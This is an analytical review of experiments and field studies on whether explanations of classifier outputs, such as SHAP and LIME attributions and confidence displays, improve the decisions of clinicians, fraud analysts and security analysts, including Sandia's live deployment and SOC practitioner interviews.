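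Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often overall when they saw explanations. The increase on cases where the AI was wrong was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so overreliance may still have increased substantially. Including more cases with wrong AI diagnoses could have confirmed or ruled this out.

The rise in confidence may not be due to the explanations alone. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so they had more practice by the last one. In the last phase, unlike the second, they were also told how certain the network was.

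A later version of the system did improve accuracy. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. The gain was significant among the 51 dermatologists whose eye movements the researchers tracked by webcam, but not among the 25 tracked with a more precise device.

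The researchers suggest that the result was better because the network was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and because the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust after each diagnosis. However, the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with explanations the second time, so a second look might have improved their accuracy even without explanations.

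The dermatologists may also have become more accurate simply by following the AI more often. In the eye-tracking data, they agreed with it in 85.5 per cent of cases without explanations and 87.4 per cent with them. The AI scored 86.5 per cent on its main test set, higher than the dermatologists' own accuracy. More agreement could therefore raise their accuracy even if the explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad.

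### Other medical experiments and the role of experience

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) found a larger benefit when radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations achieved a balanced accuracy of 83.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for those who saw only the AI's output, a difference of 4.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 per cent, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy images. The averages imply that radiologists judged about 77 per cent of healthy images correctly with explanations and 68 per cent without.

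Other doctors gained little from attribution maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

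Gains in trust are more common. The 2024 review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

These experiments do not consistently show that experience helps people use explanations. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Clinicians who rarely used this technique had the largest fall in accuracy when explanations were added to the AI's diagnosis. The second study found no such relationship, but it measured experience in years rather than by how often clinicians used the technique. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, boxes around regions of the image helped radiologists when the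 AI gave correct advice with low confidence, and helped the other physicians when its confidence was high.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and students who received AI feedback. The radiographers were somewhat more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but many may have qualified recently, so the groups could have differed little in experience.

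### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Fraud review offers a stricter test, because researchers can measure what each mistake costs. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional analysts who review purchases for a large online shop. A random forest gives each purchase a risk score. The shop automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones. Analysts handle most of the rest, and can approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

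The analysts reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions. They saw the purchase details alone, the details with the risk score, or both with one of five explanations. Three came from real attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. Each listed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

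Amarasinghe and colleagues measured performance by the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would lose. With the values they chose, it is

share of revenue lost = (0.8B + 3A) / 4L

Here B is the total value of legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, A is the value of frauds they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate purchases. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value because the shop may lose both the sale and the customer. A missed fraud costs three times its value because of fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 4 reflects the sale itself and later purchases by the same customer.

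| Condition | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

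The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate, partly because they passed fewer cases to senior colleagues. Adding real explanations did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations made the analysts significantly slower. Analysts performed about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones.

Analysts nevertheless rated the information worse when the explanation was random or irrelevant. They were sure of their decisions 36 per cent of the time with LIME, compared with 24 per cent when they saw only the risk score. As in the first melanoma study, real explanations increased confidence without improving decisions.

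A middling risk score does not recommend a decision, so the results cannot be divided neatly by whether the advice was right or wrong. The closest equivalent is to separate frauds from legitimate purchases. Analysts caught fewer frauds with every explanation than with the score alone. They also blocked fewer legitimate purchases, except with TreeInterpreter, where the rate was about the same. These differences were not significant. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a fall of ten percentage points in the detection rate means seven or eight more missed frauds. With so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

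The fixed order of the conditions is another weakness. All the analysts began with the purchase details alone, then saw the risk score and finally the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. By the end they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make the placebos look less distracting than they were.

### Why an earlier fraud experiment reached a different conclusion

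Jesus and colleagues tested the same three analysts and the same explanation methods in 2021. They found that the risk score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. The later experiment changed the design in several ways to match the analysts' real work.

One change in the second experiment was to make 15 per cent of the purchases fraudulent, the same share as in the cases that analysts normally review. The first experiment had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, so analysts who expected fraud to be uncommon may have approved too many.

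The first experiment also judged analysts by accuracy, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. If every purchase is worth $100, an analyst who blocks three fewer legitimate purchases but misses one more fraud saves the shop $240 and costs it $300. The analyst's accuracy rises, but the shop loses $60. In the second experiment, LIME had the highest accuracy and also the largest loss of revenue. Approving every purchase would have been 85 per cent accurate, better than any of the seven conditions, but would have lost about 13 per cent of revenue if all purchases had equal value.

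Amarasinghe and colleagues also used more purchases per condition, allowed analysts to pass cases on, and added the placebos. Because they made these changes together, we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered most. The new measure cannot fully explain the difference in results, since the risk score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The second experiment is better evidence about this shop because it is closer to the real task. But three analysts are too few to represent fraud reviewers in general, even though they were all the analysts available for this work.

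### Selecting evidence for security alerts

Security analysts also face too much information. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that selects which details of a network alert to show. They trained it on the choices of simulated analysts because records from real ones are scarce. They tested it with 13 people who were not security operations center analysts, and only one of them had used an intrusion detection system before.

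Participants classified four alerts using all the available features and four similar alerts using only those that ContextBuddy selected. A classifier had identified two alerts in each set correctly with high confidence. The other two were a false alarm and a missed attack, on which its confidence was low. In both conditions, participants also saw SHAP scores for and against each type of attack, but no recommended answer.

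| Alert | Correct with all features | Correct with selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, classifier right | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless, classifier right | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| False alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 |

Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent (p = 0.008). This is a gain of 21.1 percentage points, or about 32 per cent relative to the starting level, though the paper describes it as a 21.1 per cent improvement. The time participants took per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

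Participants had SHAP scores in both conditions, so this gain reflects the selection of features and any resulting change in the scores. It does not show that SHAP scores help. ContextBuddy calculated the scores for whichever features were on the screen, so participants received different explanations as well as fewer details. They made better decisions with the selected features, but their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower (4.95 against 5.23).

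Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false alarms. The main comparison used only two different false alarms, so the size of the improvement may depend heavily on those two. In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. Their accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent, and nobody identified the false alarm. However, this condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

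### Four explanation styles for alert triage

The 24 participants in Rajhans (2025), *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, were 12 working security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with AI recommendations and four styles of explanation. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

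The confidence display showed the AI's estimated probability that its answer was correct. The written reason justified the answer in two or three sentences, and the counterfactual described what would have changed that answer. The combined style started with the confidence display and let participants open a written reason.

| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed decisions |
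|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the combined style than with the confidence display or the written reason, but not significantly more accurate than with the counterfactual. They saw the styles in different orders, so practice is unlikely to explain the ranking. Every condition included an explanation, so it is unknown whether any style was better than the recommendation alone. None of the styles was a list of attribution scores.

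The AI's advice came from a fixed template based on a GPT model, which made it consistent but less like a working detector's advice. Rajhans does not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, so a style could have scored well because it persuaded people to accept correct recommendations, without helping them reject wrong ones. Rajhans calls the trust measure "trust calibration", but a questionnaire score cannot show whether people trusted the system at the right times. Rajhans also calls the changed decisions under the combined style "justified", although the paper's definition includes any change of mind after reading an explanation.

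### The shortage of experiments with working analysts

The 12 analysts in Rajhans's experiment were the only working security analysts in these controlled comparisons, and the results do not separate them from the students. Singh and colleagues say they trained on simulated analysts partly because experts are hard to recruit.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses simulated analysts that follow fixed rules. With a poorly designed confidence display, they investigate an alert only if the stated probability of an attack is at least 70 per cent. With the proposed display, which assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. The second rule misses fewer attacks, as expected with a lower threshold. The simulation cannot replace a test with people, because it is unknown whether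 real analysts would follow either rule. The paper includes a plan for such a test.

Researchers have also shown attributions to practitioners without measuring the practitioners' decisions. Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *More Questions than Answers?* that cyber analysts were confused when SHAP and LIME disagreed about the same piece of code. The researchers had not yet carried out a formal evaluation. None of these security studies compared working analysts' decisions with and without attribution scores, both when the advice was correct and when it was incorrect.

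## How security teams use and judge explanations at work

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, recorded how often its security analysts opened explanations on a live system and found that they seldom did. In other studies, most security practitioners said that explanations would help them.

### An experiment with spam

Sandia's two-year project combined mathematical tests of explanations with studies of their users. *SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021) reports on the whole project. The first user study, *Sage Advice?* (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021), asked 200 online workers to decide whether each of 80 emails was spam. Participants saw the sender, the subject line, a few facts such as whether the email contained a link, and a model's prediction. For most emails, they also saw SHAP scores for three or seven features,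 in a graph or a table.

The model was a random forest that had classified all 80 emails correctly. The researchers reversed some of its predictions so that half of those shown to one group of participants were wrong, compared with one in eight for the other group.

Explanations did not make participants more accurate. With the worse model, participants were right 57 per cent of the time without explanations and 57 or 58 per cent with them. With the better model, they were right 73 per cent of the time without explanations and 72 to 74 per cent with them. They would have been right 88 per cent of the time if they had accepted all of the better model's predictions.

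Both groups agreed with their model about three quarters of the time. For the worse model, this rate and the accuracy figures imply that people accepted about four fifths of its correct predictions and two thirds of its wrong ones. The two groups also reported almost the same trust (29.4 and 29.2 out of 40), although one model made four times as many errors as the other.

When the better model labelled spam as harmless, participants corrected it most often if they saw no explanation, and significantly less often with three of the four explanation formats. This is worrying, but each person saw only one such email per format. The explanations were also artificial, because they came from the model's original, correct prediction. In a real error, the scores would normally favour the wrong label.

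### Explanations on a live system

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) studied a team of 11 analysts who took turns handling security incidents. A random forest labelled PDFs and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. An analyst then decided whether to promote each alert to an "event" for deeper investigation.

The analysts already had a basic display of explanations. The researchers added a tool that used TreeSHAP to list the ten most influential features, with red bars for features that suggested malware and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file. Software recorded the analysts' clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it, without interrupting their work. In that time the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

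| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst agreed with a prediction of malicious or benign | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Average time open, for events with an opened explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The team opened explanations for 22 per cent of events before the new tool was introduced and 25 per cent after. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 3 to 60 per cent and 3 to 65 per cent, so the tool could have made the team much more or much less likely to open explanations. Detecting a rise from 22 to 50 per cent would usually take at least 40 events in each period, which would be more than a year of this team's work.

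The two periods combined are a little more informative. Analysts opened explanations in 4 of 17 events, with an interval of about 7 to 50 per cent, so this team probably handled at least half of its events without them.

The other rows of the table are less informative. The average of 724 minutes comes from only two events, one open for 52 minutes and the other for almost a day. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also state that the tool did not make analysts' decisions more accurate, but the published data record whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. The analysis also covers only promoted alerts, so it leaves out the other 2,817, which would include any attack that an analyst wrongly dismissed.

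The researchers also sent the 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one replied. This analyst strongly agreed that the explanation helped them understand how the model worked, but strongly disagreed that it showed how accurate the model was. One reply cannot represent the team. The researchers attributed the ten missing replies to work pressure, so they are not evidence of distrust.

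### Why the analysts ignored the tool

Analysts rarely opened the explanations, partly because they were in a collapsed menu in a separate program, while the classifier's prediction appeared in the analysts' main incident-tracking system. Some analysts who missed the researchers' training day gave that as their reason for not using the tool. Missed training cannot be the only reason, though, because analysts had rarely opened the older explanations either.

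Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to think they had been wrong to assume that analysts would sort alerts better if they understood the model's reasoning. An analyst needs to know whether a file is malicious, but the explanation only shows why one detector flagged it. Other detectors may give different results, particularly because automatic systems block the obvious malware and leave analysts with the harder cases. Analysts can also examine the file itself and use displays that their coworkers built around their feedback. Ignoring the explanation may therefore have been a sensible use of their time.

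The explanations were also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues give the example of a feature named "pdf_text_keyword_here", whose long red bar did not show whether the word "here" appeared unusually often or unusually rarely in the PDF. To find out, an analyst had to open the PDF, which the explanation did not link to.

The analysts seemed to trust the model already, although the researchers had expected them to be sceptical at first and to be won over by explanations. This left little room for explanations to increase trust, and made any increase difficult to detect.

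### Unfaithful and persuasive explanations

In the mathematical part of the project, Smith and colleagues compared several explanation methods with a standard of faithfulness based on Shapley values and found that none matched the model. To save computation, the methods assume that features are independent and that their effects add up, and the second assumption reduced faithfulness more than the first.

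Shapley values are only one standard, so a method that departs from them may still be correct for a different question. The analysts could not have seen such a departure by looking at the bars, so it probably does not explain why they ignored the tool.

Smith and colleagues warn that explanations may persuade people to accept the model's false positives and false negatives. They give this warning right after describing the deployment, but the evidence for it comes from the spam experiment. In that experiment, the harm appeared when the model missed spam, a false negative, and the participants were not security experts. In the live deployment, analysts opened explanations for only four events, and the researchers did not identify a wrong decision in any of them. The danger is plausible for analysts too, especially as some of the experiments on doctors suggest a similar effect, but the Sandia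 data do not establish it.

### What the model's maintainers wanted

After the disappointing deployment, the researchers interviewed the three people who kept the classifier up to date. One trained and updated it every week or month. The other two supported this work. One of them had helped create the model, and the other also worked as an analyst.

Maintainers look for files that the model got wrong or nearly got wrong, find out what those files really were, and decide whether to add them to the training data. They therefore need to know why the model made a particular prediction, which attributions are meant to show. They said explanations could help them examine errors, think of new features and find similar files. Smith and colleagues add that explanations help maintainers check a model for obvious biases, which fits other researchers' success in finding artefacts in malware detectors.

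Even so, the maintainers found the tool incomplete. All three said it should show the model's confidence, and they pointed out that it lists only ten of the hundreds of features the model uses. Suppose the ten listed scores add up to 0.2 in favour of "malicious", while hundreds of smaller scores add up to 0.3 in favour of "benign". The full list satisfies completeness, but the visible part suggests the wrong answer. Showing the total for each side would solve this.

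The contrast between the two groups is based on different kinds of evidence, because the researchers observed what analysts did but only asked maintainers what they thought. Maintainers' tasks give them good reason to value explanations more, but the researchers didn't record whether maintainers later used the explanations or built a better model as a result.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If the analysts' decisions become labels for new training data, the model could be trained on some of its own mistakes as if they were correct. The maintainer sometimes repeats the analysis of a case before using it, which reduces this risk.

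### Checking the model or understanding the attack

Interviews at other organisations suggest a similar division. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who design, manage or use tools for classifying security threats. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The rest were engineers, developers, researchers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

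Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. Checking the model involves asking whether it relied on sensible features, while understanding an attack involves finding out who is behind it, which machines it affects and what to block. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which warns the driver without identifying the fault.

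Faithfulness matters more when analysts use an explanation to check the model than when they use it to find leads. An explanation that misrepresents the model is useless for checking it. But if an explanation points an analyst to a suspicious connection and the network logs confirm an attack, the lead was useful even if the model relied on something else.

Mink and colleagues described four kinds of explanation to participants and asked whether each would help. The table shows their answers and how many of them had come across each kind in a security tool.

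| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 14 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Similar examples | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

Most of the support for highlighted features therefore came from people who had never used them. They had also heard an unusually clear example, in which the model called a file malicious because the file contacted servers known to control malware. That explanation is more helpful than a bar labelled "pdf_text_keyword_here". The answers show that practitioners would welcome a good explanation, but they don't show that current attribution methods provide one.

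One participant, an engineer, feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Another, an analyst, saw a gap between what the algorithm reports and what an analyst would do next. Participants disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would use them to decide which alerts to investigate manually, but a researcher said of high-stakes decisions that "you don't want to be 72% confident".

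Participants saw false alarms as a bigger obstacle to using machine learning than a lack of explanations, and said that too many false alarms would make them or their customers abandon a tool. Handwritten detection rules were also sometimes hard to understand. One manager described analysts tracking down whoever wrote a rule to ask what it meant.

### SHAP and LIME in a security operations centre

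In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) showed real attribution scores to ten people who worked in or supported a single security operations centre (SOC). They trained a small neural network to detect reconnaissance, the probing of a computer network before an attack, and explained one of its alerts with SHAP and LIME. For comparison, participants also saw an alert from a signature, a handwritten rule triggered when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second.

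Participants found the signature's alert easy to understand but narrow. The attributions gave them new ideas, and one participant said they showed features "I never would have thought of checking". That person expected to work faster with them, but the group did not think they saved time compared with the signature. Participants also felt that the attributions took more skill to use and did not explain enough to support a decision.

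The study did not test whether the new ideas were good. SHAP's top three features were an unusual protocol value (0.18), a limit of 254 network hops per packet (0.14) and a TCP window size of zero (0.09). TCP is the protocol behind most web traffic. Traffic with the unusual protocol value carries no TCP data, so the third feature follows from the first and is not separate evidence. The hop limit might be a real sign of reconnaissance or a quirk of the network where the training data were recorded. Surprising features like these need checking before experts use them routinely.

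Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the model's details from analysts because they thought only developers needed them. They changed their minds after the interviews, in which many participants wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME provided. This makes the distinction between analysts and maintainers less clear. A likely reason for the difference from Sandia is that these participants were seeing an unfamiliar model in an interview, while Sandia's analysts already trusted their classifier and had a queue of alerts to deal with.

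When asked what makes a good alert, participants mostly named things that no attribution method supplies. They wanted to know where the sensor sat in the network, what earlier alerts of the same type had turned out to be, and how often the signature or model had been right. That record of accuracy would also help them decide how much to rely on the next alert.

### Accepting less accurate outputs

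Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They give no survey figures for this, only a remark by one analyst, who said that extra information that was 60 per cent accurate would still save time about 60 per cent of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to believe it. The remark concerns the accuracy of the explanation rather than of the model's prediction.

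The reasoning also leaves out the cost of being misled. Suppose a correct explanation saves s minutes and a wrong one wastes c minutes. At 60 per cent accuracy, the average saving per alert is

0.6s − 0.4c

If 60% of explanations are correct, they save analysts time on average only when a wrong explanation wastes less than 1.5 times as much time as a correct one saves. If a correct explanation saves 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10, analysts lose an average of 1 minute per alert. A wrong explanation that leads them to dismiss a real attack could do far more harm.

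Learning from experience would help, but analysts learn more from false alarms than from missed attacks, because they usually discover that an alarm was false when they investigate it but may never find out that they dismissed a real attack. They could therefore learn to doubt the tool's alarms while still trusting it when it labels activity as harmless.

The value of this willingness depends on what the analyst does with the explanation. Participants liked explanations that mentioned, for example, a web domain from a known phishing campaign. An analyst can look up the domain and base the decision on a confirmed fact, so an imperfect model does less harm. But if the analyst accepts the alert only because the reason sounds relevant, the explanation has increased trust without justifying it. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even random highlighting raised people's trust.

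Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with detail, then falls when there is too much. Their published examples do not show the fall. The average trust score is 4.8 out of 10 for explanations with little detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers assigned these scores themselves when they coded the interviews. They also rated some comments as "high" detail even though the analyst was praising clear instructions on what to do next.

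The interviews are better evidence about preferences. Analysts sorting new alerts wanted a short summary and the next steps, and some said they skipped long explanations. They preferred more detail for later investigations and reports. The researchers propose CORTEX, a system that adapts explanations to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. They report that it cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated test. But they do not say how many people took part or how they ran the test, so the figures cannot establish a benefit.

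### What people say and what they do

Only one of these studies explained a neural network, and only one recorded what analysts did with explanations during real work.

| Study | Participants | Model explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stites and colleagues | 200 online workers | Random forest | Decisions in an experiment |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues, deployment | 11 analysts | Random forest | Logs of real work |
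| Nyre-Yu and colleagues, interviews | 3 model maintainers | Random forest | Opinions |
| Eriksson and Grov | 10 SOC staff | Small neural network | Opinions of example alerts |
| Mink and colleagues | 18 practitioners | None in particular | Opinions of described examples |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 248 surveyed, 24 interviewed | None in particular | Opinions, partly of sample displays |

TreeSHAP relies on the structure of decision trees, so its faithfulness at Sandia is little evidence that attributions for neural networks are faithful. But the analysts' reasons for ignoring it would also apply to neural networks, because an explanation in a separate program would be just as easy to overlook and analysts would still have the file itself to examine. None of the studies tested integrated gradients or LRP, the methods that did best in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison on security models.

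Smith and colleagues found that explanations at Sandia often went unused "despite a desire" to have them. Analysts can easily ask for an explanation in an interview, but opening one at work takes time from the next alert. The logs therefore deserve more weight than the interviews on whether attributions help analysts sort alerts, though interviews remain the better guide to what an explanation should contain. The logs are still thin evidence because they cover one team and one awkwardly placed tool, over a period no later than 2021, and they cannot show whether an explanation was useful once an analyst had opened it.

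A stronger field study would show the explanation next to the prediction in the analysts' main system, but only for a random half of alerts. Other experts would later determine what each file was, including a sample of those the analysts had dismissed. Sandia's team promoted an alert only about every five days, but its classifier produced about 36 alerts a day, so a study of all alerts could collect 1,000 cases in a month.
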